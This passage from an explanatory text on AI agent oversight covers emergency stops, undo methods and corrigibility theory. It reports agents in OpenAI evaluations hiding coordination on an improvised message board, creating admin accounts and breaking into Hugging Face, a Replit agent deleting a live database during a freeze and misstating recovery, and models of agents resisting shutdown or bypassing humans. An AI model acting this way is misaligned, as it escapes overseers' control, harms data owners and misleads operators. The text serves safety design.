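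Category 2 is a pause and doesn't qualify as an emergency stop. The first edition of the emergency-stop standard, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (1996), allows only categories 0 and 1 and requires the stop to remove power from the parts that move the machine. An agent's equivalent of power is its ability to act on other systems. If a paused agent can still log in to the bank, a single software fault or hurried click could cause it to pay again.

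An abrupt stop can do more harm than an orderly one when it interrupts a half-finished operation. Suppose the agent has sent the $60,000 order but has not yet marked the invoice as paid. If the operator kills it then, the accounts still show an unpaid invoice, and the next day's run may pay it again. An orderly stop would record the payment first. The current emergency-stop standard, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), notes that some equipment may have to keep running during a stop, such as a magnetic chuck, which holds a part in place during machining. Likewise, the accounts-payable agent's log and its check for duplicate payments should stay on.

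An abrupt stop is better when each further action does damage or when an attacker may be steering the agent, because an orderly shutdown gives the agent more time to act. The designer can limit this risk by defining "the current action" narrowly, for example as one payment and its record rather than the whole batch. Fixed code in the harness should do the cleanup by a deadline, after which the harness revokes the agent's credentials even if the cleanup is unfinished.

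The operator can't weigh all this in a few seconds. Under ISO's rules, a person should be able to press an emergency stop without having to consider the consequences. For an agent, this means the designer decides in advance whether each tool stops abruptly or in an orderly way, and the operator has one button.

Several of the other rules apply to AI agents almost unchanged. A single human action has to trigger the stop, which rules out an "Are you sure?" box. The stop has to be available at all times and override every other function, so it can't share a channel with a chat that may be busy. The 1996 edition warns about portable control panels that can be disconnected, because someone may mistake a disconnected control for a working one. Yue's phone posed a similar problem, since it accepted her messages without stopping anything.

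Once someone presses the button, the agent must stay stopped and ignore every start command until a person deliberately resets the stop. Many servers, however, run a supervisor program that restarts any process that ends unexpectedly, so an operator who kills the agent may see it return seconds later. The system therefore has to record the stop outside the agent's process, and the supervisor has to check that record before restarting anything. Resetting the stop must not restart the agent, and the instructions must require an inspection before the reset. In the clerk's case, she first finds out why the account number was wrong, then clears the stop, and then restarts the agent as a separate step.

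### How much happens before the stop

ISO treats an emergency stop as an addition to other safeguards and forbids using it as a substitute for them. With agents, a strong reason for this rule is the delay before a stop takes effect:

actions after the first wrong one = action rate × (time to notice + time to decide + time to take effect)

Suppose an agent acts every 2 seconds. The operator takes 60 seconds to notice a problem and 20 to decide, and the stop takes 10 seconds to work. In those 90 seconds, the agent takes 90 ÷ 2 = 45 more actions. The table changes one thing at a time.

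| Change | Notice | Decide | Take effect | Further actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60 s | 20 s | 10 s | 45 |
| Faster stop | 60 s | 20 s | 2 s | 41 |
| Quicker decision | 60 s | 10 s | 10 s | 40 |
| Earlier alert | 10 s | 20 s | 10 s | 20 |
| Agent slowed to one action every 6 seconds | 60 s | 20 s | 10 s | 15 |
| Stop that waits for a 15-minute token to expire | 60 s | 20 s | 900 s | 490 |

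A faster button makes little difference because most of the delay comes before anyone presses it. An earlier alert helps much more, and so does slowing the agent down. But a slow stop can cancel these gains, as the last row shows. Yue noticed the problem and objected within minutes, and most of the delay after that was in the stop taking effect. Counting actions can also understate the harm, because one command can delete hundreds of emails. Sub-agents multiply the total, so ten of them working at the original pace would take 450 further actions.

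The accounts-payable agent is slower, at one action every 14 seconds, so a 90-second delay lets through about six actions. On average only 0.2 of them would be higher-tier, but payments tend to come in bursts. If the 10:00 run sends 20 orders in ten seconds, they will all reach the bank before anyone can notice a mistake and stop them. The harness can prevent this by allowing only one higher-tier action every 30 seconds, so that no more than three go through during the 90-second delay. This would slow the work only slightly, because all 60 of the day's higher-tier actions would still fit into half an hour.

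### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, the models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The delays lasted days or weeks, and the longest was not in noticing the break-in.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and cases of internet access that the rules did not allow. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27 and responders traced it to agents using the message board, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. On July 5, after an outage, the security team opened an incident, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the affected service. The evaluations then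 resumed. The leaders handling that response did not know about the message board, and by July 8 the agents had a new one. The break-in at Hugging Face began on July 11, two weeks after the alert.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first, without knowing whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a monitoring system that uses a language model to separate security signals from everyday noise. The company revoked and replaced the affected credentials, rebuilt the compromised machines and disclosed the intrusion on July 16. The agents had moved through its systems over a weekend, and the company has since improved its alerting to page someone within minutes of a serious signal on any day of the week.

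OpenAI acted after a second alert, on July 19, about unusual activity involving credentials. According to its technical report, the halt had to reach most of the items in the first table of this section. OpenAI stopped the active evaluation runs and then blocked new ones. In the first hours of July 20, responders shut down six groups of software containers that the models had created, disabled 311 repositories that served as the message board, and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had also created. Revoking only the credentials that OpenAI had issued would have left those accounts in place. OpenAI also initially cut outbound network access for the research workloads.

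Confirming the halt took longer. By July 23, staff had reported that everything running on that family of models was shut down. On July 29, they found another checkpoint, a saved version of the model, still running with little traffic. It had kept running for ten days after the alert, probably because responders were working from a list that left it out.

OpenAI now aims for its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the teams paged can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This seems like the right default because it requires people to justify continuing, whereas the air traffic controllers Dekker and Woods studied found it hard to justify intervening early. OpenAI is also working on software that would end an evaluation if nobody answers the page.

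An hour is still a long time for fast agents. Hugging Face's log of the attack held more than 17,000 events, or about 240 an hour if spread evenly over three days. OpenAI estimates, with hindsight, that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. The June 27 alert came much earlier than that page would have. An early page helps only if the person who receives it is prepared to stop the work.

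### Stopping one agent, a fleet or a whole service

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on August 20, 2026. Its main demand, according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, is that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt an agent's activity immediately. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, adds that this includes cutting network access and links to the model's infrastructure. The advice also favours short-lived credentials and warns against relying only on the model's own safeguards. In a separate statement about recent incidents, NCSC chief technology officer Ollie Whitehouse called for real-time oversight and said relying on detection after the fact "will not be enough".

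The advice is sound, but the organisation has to define "immediately" in seconds before anyone can build to it, and decide how much to unplug. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* summarises earlier NCSC guidance, which tells organisations to decide, before deploying an agent, who can stop it. Who has that authority may depend on how much is being stopped. The table uses an imagined company with 20 agents like the one in the payment example.

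| What the operator stops | When it fits | What may keep going | Delayed by a one-hour stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | One run has gone wrong | Other agents with the same fault | 250 actions |
| A fleet | Many agents share a faulty instruction, tool or model | Agents missing from the list | 5,000 actions |
| The model service | The model itself is unsafe | Scheduled jobs, running scripts and agents that can switch to another model | 5,000 actions, plus all other work that uses the model |

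ISO defines an emergency stop's span of control as the part of the machinery it covers. By default this is the whole machine, but it can be smaller where stopping everything would create new hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily. For an agent, the natural default is the agent and everything it has started. The standard also requires that anyone at the button be able to tell what it covers. A button marked only "Stop" in an office with 20 agents doesn't meet that requirement.

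A fleet stop depends on how runs are labeled. OpenAI is building a tool that halts evaluations by type of workload, type of agent or task, so that responders don't have to find each run by hand. The checkpoint OpenAI found on July 29 shows how such a tool can fail. Finding the gaps in a drill does less harm than finding them in an incident.

Stopping the model service, a capability that some bills would require of developers, may not stop every agent. Some harnesses switch to a second provider when the first stops responding, and they would do the same after a deliberate shutdown, so the operator would need to disable this switching as part of the stop. A service-wide stop also cuts off people whose agents are working properly, perhaps in the middle of an operation that does harm if left half done.

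A central stop is also a target, because someone who gains control of it can halt every payment on the day suppliers are due their money, or disable the stop and leave the agents running. Neither the OpenClaw case nor the Hugging Face incident involved an attacker misusing a stop, but the second danger is now plausible. Axios reports that the 956 secrets OpenAI's agents could read included credentials for sensors belonging to its security monitoring tool. OpenAI's technical report advises assuming that models may attack the control environment itself, and using several independent controls so that no single failure disables them all. The stop should therefore run under accounts that the agent's credentials can't reach, and there should be a separate way to cut off the bank login. It also makes sense to let anyone in the office stop one agent, because a false alarm does little harm, but to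 require stronger proof of identity for stopping the whole fleet or resetting a stop.

The other drawback is outages. The 1996 standard requires a machine with a pull-rope emergency stop to stop automatically if the rope breaks. An agent can work the same way if its harness needs a fresh permission from the stop service every ten seconds and halts when none arrives. An attacker then can't keep the agents running by knocking the stop service offline, but any fault in that service halts all the agents within ten seconds. If the permission lasted 15 minutes, the agents would keep running through most short faults, but a stop that relied on its expiry could take 15 minutes to work.

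The harness can use both, requiring a ten-second permission for higher-tier actions and a 15-minute one for the rest. A five-minute failure of the stop service would delay about 400 actions across the 20 agents if every action needed a ten-second permission, but only about a dozen with this split.

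## Making actions reversible

Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done. If the accounts-payable agent has put wrong due dates on 40 invoices, the operator can halt it in seconds, but the dates will still be wrong. Correcting them is quick only if the harness saved the old dates before the agent changed them, so most of the work of undoing an action has to be done beforehand.

### Acting first and judging afterwards

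In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for relying on undo. They argued that people struggle to check the code or commands an agent proposes but can often judge the result easily. The operator would let the agent act, look at the outcome, and then keep or undo it.

Some actions can't be undone. For these, the GoEX paper proposes "damage confinement", which means limiting what the agent can reach so that the worst outcome is tolerable. For example, a user might let an agent read email but not send it. GoEX, the paper's software for running agents' actions, searches the user's request for the name of a service and releases the password for that service. A request to send a Slack message therefore releases the Slack password but not the one for the user's bank.

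Confinement is sensible, but it requires a decision before the agent acts, which the proposal was meant to avoid. It also helps less when the job itself is dangerous. An agent that pays invoices needs access to the bank, so its limits have to be things like a daily spending cap. Judging the result works only if mistakes are visible in it, and a payment to the wrong account looks normal in the ledger until the supplier complains. Patil and colleagues concede that checking the process may be better for some work, such as an audit report, and paying invoices seems similar. They describe a design and working software but don't report how often its undo succeeds.

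### Undo methods and their limits

| Method | What the harness prepares | What it can't undo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Snapshot or version control | A copy of the data from before the change | Effects outside the copied system, such as a payment |
| Draft or staged execution | A separate version that takes effect on release | Anything after release |
| Soft deletion | Hidden records, kept for a set time | Deletions older than that, or a leak before the deletion |
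| Delayed release | A queue for outgoing messages and payments | A message that someone has read after its release |
| Compensating action | A counter-step for each step | A disclosure of data, or a payment that the recipient has withdrawn |

With snapshots, the harness copies the data before a batch of work, and the operator restores the copy if the batch goes wrong. Version control does this for files by storing each version. Restoring can be fast. *Cordon* (2026), a system that groups an agent's actions so that it can abort them together, rolled back changes in a median of 4.17 milliseconds in scripted tests without a live model. The rollback took 2.9% of the recovery time, and most of the rest was spent running the failed step and checking that the task could resume.

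The bigger problem is that a restore also discards good work. If the operator restores the accounts at 10:00 to their 9:00 state, she loses about 42 of the agent's edits and everything her colleagues entered in that hour. She also loses the record of any payments sent since 9:00, so the agent may pay those invoices again on its next run, as can happen after an abrupt stop. Before the agent restarts, the harness has to compare the restored accounts with the bank's list of payments.

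A harness that undoes an agent's file edits also needs to restore the conversation to the same point, or the model continues as though the edits still existed. But if the harness keeps nothing from the failed attempt, the model may repeat the mistake. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the files and conversation together and carries forward information from the failed attempt.

Staged execution keeps the agent's work separate until a person or a check releases it. For example, the agent could prepare the 10:00 payment file as a draft, and the harness would send it to the bank only after checking every account number. GoEX can do this with databases by holding a transaction open until the user commits it, but this makes other users wait. The agent can't stage a step whose real outcome it needs, such as a supplier's answer to a question. Staging also doesn't protect information the agent sends out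 during preparation, for example by looking up a supplier's account number on an outside website.

Soft deletion hides a record immediately but erases it only after a set period, such as 30 days. The agent's credentials must not allow it to erase hidden records early, or it could make the deletion permanent with one more command. If the company doesn't control the system that holds the data, the harness can keep its own copy. Patil and colleagues suggest this for email, where the harness would save each message before deleting it.

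Delayed release works like a veto window but doesn't prompt anyone to review the action. The delay still helps because other people and automatic checks may catch a mistake before the email or payment goes out.

### Compensating actions

Some steps take effect immediately, and restoring a copy can't reverse them. The harness can prepare a counter-step for each one that makes up for its effect. This method comes from databases, where Garcia-Molina and Salem described it in 1987 as a "saga". A saga splits a long job into steps that each take effect on their own, and pairs each with a counter-step. If the third step fails, the system runs the counter-step for the second and then the one for the first.

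| Step | Counter-step |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Create a record for a new supplier | Deactivate the record |
| 2. Approve the supplier's invoice | Withdraw the approval |
| 3. Pay $60,000 | Ask the bank to cancel, or the recipient to return the money |
| 4. Email the supplier that the money is on its way | Email a correction |

The steps are undone in reverse order because later steps depend on earlier ones. If the harness deactivated the supplier's record first, the clerk might no longer have the contact details she needs to get the money back. Only the first two counter-steps are certain to work. The third needs someone else's cooperation, and the fourth leaves the supplier with two emails, the first of which it may already have acted on. If the recipient has withdrawn the $60,000, the company is left with a claim against the recipient instead of the money.

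In several systems, a language model writes the counter-steps that undo an agent's actions. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, which generates them when it plans the job, and STRATUS, where a separate undo agent keeps a list of executed actions and reverses them. GoEX can have a model generate each action's reverse, then test the pair on a copy of the files or a small imitation of the database. A plausible pair can still be wrong, and Patil and colleagues give the example that "delete Slack message" is not enough to reverse "send Slack message", because the delete command may also need the number of messages to remove. When a guarantee is needed, they let developers write the pairs in advance and restrict the agent to those.

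*POLAR* generates a recovery sequence from a formal description of how the tools relate, and shows it before anyone approves the action. It checks the agent's proposed steps against the current state but doesn't fully simulate the state that would follow, so the recovery sequence could still fail. Showing the sequence early helps anyway, because a reviewer who sees that the only way to undo a transfer is to "ask the recipient to return it" will probably check the account number more carefully.

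### How often agents recover

Evidence on whether these methods work is recent. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found rollback in 27 of the 435 works it covered and no measurement of recovery in any of them. Several other 2026 studies do measure recovery, but they test whether an agent can finish a job cleanly after a fault, not whether an operator who asks for an undo gets one.

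*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested a common fault in which a service carries out an action but its confirmation never arrives. Each job ran twice under the same random seed, once normally and once with the fault. The agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs. Where the normal run succeeded, they recovered from the fault only 46.7% of the time. Agents that simply tried again caused a duplicate effect in 53.3% of trials, which in one job meant sending a wire transfer twice.

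The best protection was an idempotency key, a label on each request that lets the receiving service detect a repeat and avoid acting on it again. Keys raised recovery on the wire-transfer job from 65% to 100%, but only three of the 12 test jobs used a service that supported them. Average recovery across all 12 rose from 42.8% to 53.5%, a gain too uneven to be statistically reliable. The main experiment used two small open models, although Sah and colleagues found the same gap between normal work and recovery in commercial ones. For the accounts-payable agent, the bank's support for these keys may matter more than the company's choice of model.

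*Atomix* (2026) reports a larger gain for a system that combines retries, compensation and protection against duplicates. On simulated retail tasks with a 30% fault rate, 57% of the system's runs succeeded with no leftover or duplicate effects, compared with 0–7% for the alternatives, including a saga. This is a stress test, since few offices would tolerate tools that fail so often, but even the best system fell short in 43% of runs.

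In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied naturally occurring failures in which an agent's own code crashed after some of its actions had taken effect. They replayed recorded runs and compared the databases before and after. The agent's attempt to recover did further harm in 30 of 143 confirmed cases, an estimated rate of 24.6% after adjusting for how they drew the sample. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated an action. In others the agent deleted data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product, and in three it emptied a shopping cart that existed before it started. The agent had not repaired the harm by the end of the run in any of the 30 cases. Nearly all the confirmed cases came from one simulated shopping app, and more than half came from a single setup, so the rate may be quite different elsewhere.

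In a small pilot, Trofimov and Novikov also let the model supply the idempotency keys. This didn't detectably help, because the model gave the same operation a new key when it retried. Keys that the harness derives from an action's content would have caught all the harmful actions in 14 to 18 of the 30 cases, but they would also have matched legitimate repeats. For example, two monthly payments of $400 to the same supplier would get the same key. A key based on the invoice number would distinguish them.

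Compensation has a similar weakness, as Trofimov and Novikov note, because it requires knowing which actions took effect. An agent that has lost track of this shouldn't improvise a way to undo them. The harness should query the bank or database to find out what happened, then run the compensating steps someone prepared.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. By SaaStr's account, the agent deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. It did so during a freeze on changes, after eleven warnings in capital letters. The people at SaaStr had not realised that the test and live versions of their app shared a database.

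Lemkin then asked about getting the data back. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, he wrote that the agent had said a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. But the rollback worked. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide already said rollback covered database changes. According to Fortune (2025), the agent had also written, "I destroyed months of work in seconds", which made the loss sound final.

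SaaStr describes the false statement as deception, but also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups and rollback, which seems enough to explain the error. A language model can produce a fluent answer without having the facts, and Lemkin could not tell from the wording that this answer was a guess. SaaStr writes that the answer nearly prevented the recovery.

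Replit responded by separating test and live databases, adding a one-click restore and giving the agent the documentation. Documentation makes a wrong answer less likely, but an operator who asks the agent is still relying on text the model generates. The harness should show the operator how to undo an action, because it can query the database for restore points and display the results. For the accounts-payable agent, it might display "Restore point 9:40, available until Friday. Restoring discards 12 later edits. Three payments sent since then will stand." If the query fails, the display should read "unknown" rather than "impossible", which may persuade the operator to give up. An agent that wrongly describes a deletion as reversible is just as dangerous, because the operator may then approve it.

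Replit's guide also warns that a rollback discards the agent's conversation after the restore point, so an operator who wants to find out what went wrong should save the log first.

### Holding payments

Outgoing payments are the agent's hardest actions to reverse, which is a reason to hold them for a time before release. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how often payments are wrong and how likely someone is to notice an error before the payment is sent.

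Suppose the agent makes 40 payments a day, 35 of $400 and five of $40,000. One in 1,000 is still wrong when it is ready to send, and the company permanently loses half of the money it sends by mistake. Each hour that the harness holds a wrong payment, there is a 20% chance that someone discovers the error. Each hour of delay costs an average of 50 cents per payment, in late fees and time spent answering suppliers.

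Without a hold, the expected daily loss is 35 × 0.001 × $200 = $7 on the small payments and 5 × 0.001 × $20,000 = $100 on the large ones. A hold of t hours catches a fraction 1 − 0.8^t of the errors.

| Hold | Errors caught | All payments: loss avoided | All payments: cost of delay | Large only: loss avoided | Large only: cost of delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 20% | $21.40 | $20.00 | $20.00 | $2.50 |
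| 2 hours | 36% | $38.52 | $40.00 | $36.00 | $5.00 |
| 4 hours | 59% | $63.17 | $80.00 | $59.04 | $10.00 |
| 8 hours | 83% | $89.05 | $160.00 | $83.22 | $20.00 |

Holding every payment for four hours loses the company about $17 a day, while holding only the large ones gains it $49. Small payments account for $70 of the $80 daily cost of holding every payment, but only $4 of the benefit. On these assumptions, even a one-hour hold saves more than it costs only on payments above $5,000.

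The result depends heavily on the chance of discovering an error. If that chance falls from 20% to 2% an hour, a four-hour hold on the large payments avoids $7.76 of loss but costs $10. Many payment errors are discovered only after the money has gone out and the supplier asks where it is, which can't happen during a hold. Held payments therefore need a check, such as an automatic comparison with each supplier's past account numbers or a phone call to the supplier. The cost of delay is easier to reduce, because the agent can prepare large payments a day early.

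### The share of irreversible actions

The five large payments are only 0.25% of the agent's 2,000 daily actions, but they account for 93% of the expected loss from wrong payments. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's own model, Claude, to rate 998,481 tool calls made through its API, the interface that other companies' software uses to reach the model. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that small share could likewise account for much of the potential harm.

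The 0.8% figure suggests that undo methods could cover most of what agents do. But it still represents about 8,000 calls in the sample, and it doesn't measure how much harm each could do or how often they go wrong. The share also depends heavily on what else the agents were doing. An agent with 16 irreversible actions among 2,000 has a share of 0.8%. If it starts reading each record twice and its total rises to 4,000, the share halves but the danger stays the same. Nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's sample came from software engineering, and sampling by call gives extra weight to jobs with many small steps, such as repeated file edits.

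Claude also rated each call without seeing the whole sequence it belonged to, and Anthropic couldn't always tell real actions from tests. Whether an action is reversible often depends on facts outside the call. For example, a delete command can be reversed only if the database has a recent backup.

Being able to reverse changes also doesn't protect against harm from actions that change nothing. One group of calls in Anthropic's data retrieved patients' medical records for the people requesting them. Claude gave this group an average risk score of 4.4 out of 10, higher than the 3.6 for deploying fixes to live web applications. Operators can usually replace a faulty fix with the previous version, but they can't undo the disclosure of a diagnosis to the wrong person.

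## Designing an agent that accepts being overridden

A harness can stop an agent and undo some of its work without the agent's cooperation. But the harness covers only what its designers anticipated, and the agent affects whether the operator sees a reason to step in. The agent writes the payment description that the clerk reads before she approves, and it often decides whether to ask her a question. If its goals gave it a reason to avoid interruptions, it could weaken the override without disabling the stop button, for example by describing a doubtful payment as routine.

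### Why an agent might avoid being stopped

Suppose the accounts-payable agent always chooses the actions it expects to get the most invoices paid on time. If the clerk stops it at noon, it will pay fewer. As the AI researcher Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're ...". The agent will therefore favor actions that make a stop less likely, even though nobody gave it a goal of staying switched on.

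The conclusion depends on the agent's other goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have many goals, possibly including respect for people's wishes, so staying on may help with one goal and conflict with another. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges a well-known mathematical version of the argument, partly because feasible technical solutions could defeat it. Even if these objections hold, an agent may still resist being stopped, depending on which goals it gets from training and how it weighs them, which is hard to check from outside.

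### What corrigibility requires

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction. They list four demands.

| Demand | For the accounts-payable agent |
| --- | --- |
| Tolerate, and preferably help, attempts to alter it or turn it off | It halts the payment run when the clerk says so |
| Don't manipulate or deceive the people in charge | It doesn't call a changed account number routine |
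| Repair broken safety measures, or at least report them | It reports that the stop button has lost its connection |
| Preserve people's control as it changes or creates new agents | The helper agents it starts also obey the stop |

For a shutdown button, they turn this into five requirements on the agent's goal. The goal must favour normal work until the button is pressed, favour shutting down once it is pressed, give no reason to prevent a press, give no reason to cause one, and favour creating only helpers that also obey the button.

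The obvious approach is to reward the agent for normal work until somebody presses the shutdown button, and for shutting down after that. Suppose normal work is worth 10 points and there is a 50% chance that somebody presses the button. The agent can also give up 1 point of normal work to lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%.

| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
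| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.0 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The agent does best by preventing the button press if a press earns it a reward of 0, and by causing one if the reward is 20. It leaves the button alone only when the rewards for a press and for normal work are about equal, which won't last because the value of normal work changes during the day.

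A method called utility indifference keeps the agent's expected utility the same whether or not the shutdown button is pressed, by recalculating a compensating amount of utility as circumstances change. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent shuts down when the button is pressed and won't give up any normal work to make a press more or less likely. But it also won't give up any work to keep the helper agents it builds stoppable, so if making a helper obey the button takes even a second longer, it leaves that feature out.

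The compensation can also give the agent a reason to have itself shut down when it gets bad news. In their example, the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. It could instead build an arm that presses its own shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, when the agent gets 10 points. The compensation makes a press worth as much as the agent expects to get when the button is unpressed, so the agent values the whole plan at 10. An accounts-payable agent built this way could arrange for someone to stop it on any day when many invoices were going to be late.

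Soares and colleagues also reject adding penalties for deception or for blocking the button. The agent would still benefit from finding a way to deceive or block that the penalties don't cover, and they think running a program that searches for one is already a mistake. In 2015 they knew of no goal that met all five requirements.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from a different kind of agent, one that aims to do what is best for the human but is uncertain what that is. The agent treats the human's decision to stop it as evidence of what is best.

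Let U be the value to the human of an action the agent could take. The agent doesn't know U but assigns a probability to each value U might have. E[U] is the average of those values, weighted by probability.

| What the agent does | Expected value |
| --- | --- |
| Acts without asking | E[U] |
| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Proposes the action and lets the human decide | E[max(U, 0)] |

The last row assumes a perfect human, who allows the action when U is positive and blocks it when U is negative. The result is the larger of U and 0, so its average can't be below E[U] or 0. An agent that is uncertain about U therefore never does worse on average by deferring, and it does better if U could be either positive or negative.

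Suppose an agent proposes a payment that has an 80% chance of being good, worth +10, and a 20% chance of being bad, worth −50. Acting without asking has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2. Switching off is worth 0. Deferring to a human who never misjudges a payment has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = +8, because the human blocks every bad payment.

Real operators miss some bad actions. If the clerk allows every good payment but blocks only 13.6% of the bad ones (a rate explained under "How people respond to frequent prompts"), deferring to her is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.864 × 50 = −0.64, which is better than acting without asking but worse than doing nothing. With these numbers, asking her is better than doing nothing only if she blocks more than 20% of the bad payments.

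### When the human or the agent is wrong

If the clerk's only mistake is to let some bad payments through, deferring to her is less valuable, but the agent still has no reason to bypass her, because every payment she blocks is bad. The agent has a reason to bypass her if she also blocks good payments by mistake, and that reason is strongest when the agent is very sure that the payment is good. In the table, one agent estimates a 20% chance that the payment is bad and the other estimates 2%.

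| | Agent estimates 20% | Agent estimates 2% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act without asking | −2.00 | +8.80 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect human | +8.00 | +9.80 |
| Defer to a human who blocks 13.6% of bad payments | −0.64 | +8.94 |
| Defer to a human who also blocks 5% of good payments | −1.04 | +8.45 |

In the last row, the confident agent calculates that it does better by skipping the clerk. That is the better policy if its 2% estimate is correct, but if the true figure is 20%, skipping her lowers the outcome from −1.04 to −2, and the agent can't detect the mistake from its own calculation. This is another reason to use fixed rules to determine which actions need approval, rather than let the agent decide.

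Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for an agent whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain from deferring = σ² × R − |μ| × C

R measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action when it is slightly better, and C is the chance that the human overrules the agent's best guess. Deferring is more attractive when the agent is unsure and the human tends to allow better actions, and less attractive when the agent expects a large benefit or loss and the human often overrules it. In the paper's example of when deferring is wrong, a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

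Making an agent less certain gives it more reason to defer, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent more uncertain than its evidence warrants produces less value, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They recommend making the uncertainty accurate, which is difficult for a language model. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a human who sometimes chooses badly and finds that an agent without uncertainty will disable its off switch, and that an uncertain agent may still do so.

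Soares and colleagues had already objected to relying on uncertainty. They imagine an agent that must maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what produces it. The agent might study which drugs work best and still resist being turned off, because its designers told it to learn the wrong thing. In terms of the game, the true value of U isn't among the possibilities the agent considers, so it misreads the human's objection. The game also assumes that the human's decision is the agent's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with other sources might disable the switch, consult those sources, and decide for itself.

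Another assumption is that the human knows enough to judge. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption by letting the human and the agent see different things. Suppose the agent has seen reliable confirmation from the supplier for half of all payments to a new account, and these payments are worth +10. The other half are worth +10 if the clerk recognises the account and −50 if she doesn't. She recognises half the accounts in each group but can't see the confirmations.

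If the agent always asks, she has to block every account she doesn't recognise, including the confirmed ones, and the result averages +5. If it pays the confirmed half without asking and refers the rest to her, the average rises to +7.5. An agent acting in her interest would therefore bypass her half the time, even though she makes the best possible decision with what she knows. If the agent shows her the confirmation, she can approve those payments herself, which also averages +7.5 and leaves her in control. An approval request should include the agent's evidence as well as the action.

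### Agents that learn from interruptions

An agent that learns from experience may also learn to avoid interruptions. Suppose it can send payments through either of two systems. A run on the first earns 10 points, but a clerk interrupts half of these runs, which then earn nothing. A run on the second earns 6 points, and the clerk cannot interrupt it. An agent that averages what it actually earned will value the first system at 5 points and the second at 6, so it will come to favour the second.

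Orseau and Armstrong studied this problem in 2016 under the name safe interruptibility. They treated an interruption as something that forces the agent to follow a different policy for a while. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, some learning methods still find the policy that would be best without interruptions, provided that interruptions are not too frequent. These "off-policy" methods can estimate how well one policy would do while the agent is following another. In the example, the agent would still value the first system at 10.

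This is nearly the opposite of the off-switch game, where the agent should learn from a stop. Each approach suits different stops. The agent should learn from a stop if the clerk blocks a payment because the account number is wrong, but it should learn nothing about payments if she stops it because the office is closing early. A harness can help by recording the reason for each stop. The reason matters even if the agent doesn't learn while it works, because a developer may later use its logs as training data. If the developer scores every interrupted run as a failure, the next model could learn to avoid interruptions.

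### The shutdown problem

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) describes the difficulty of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems about why this is hard. Words like "prefers" describe how the agent chooses and don't imply feelings.

The first theorem is that an agent that prefers the outcome where the button stays unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers the outcome where it is pressed will try to cause a press. The second suggests that an agent able to distinguish outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The third is that an agent that cares about later results will give up some results now to influence a later press, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up. If preventing a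 stop today would let it pay 100 more invoices tomorrow, an agent that values tomorrow's work at half of today's would give up as many as 50 invoices today, and one that values it at 99% would give up as many as 99.

The theorems hold only if the agent meets certain conditions. For example, its preference between two outcomes must not change when other options become available, and it must care only about the consequences of tampering with the button, not the tampering itself. An agent that reliably leaves the button alone must violate at least one condition, so Thornley intends the list as a guide for designers trying to build one.

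Thorstad disputes the condition about tampering. An agent may well favour carrying on before anyone asks it to stop, but a request to stop is new information, which suggests that carrying on would turn out badly. An agent that cares about people's wishes would also distinguish between ignoring a request and never receiving one. Thornley argues that an aversion to tampering would be hard to train. Thorstad replies that designers need to train it specifically only if the agent is already inclined to ignore requests.

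The disagreement is therefore partly about how well training carries over to new situations. Thorstad's view seems plausible when a known operator makes a clear request, since training already rewards models for following instructions. That training offers less protection when the request is ambiguous or the agent has lost it, as when OpenClaw shortened its conversation and dropped Summer Yue's instruction to wait.

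### Making the agent neutral about when it stops

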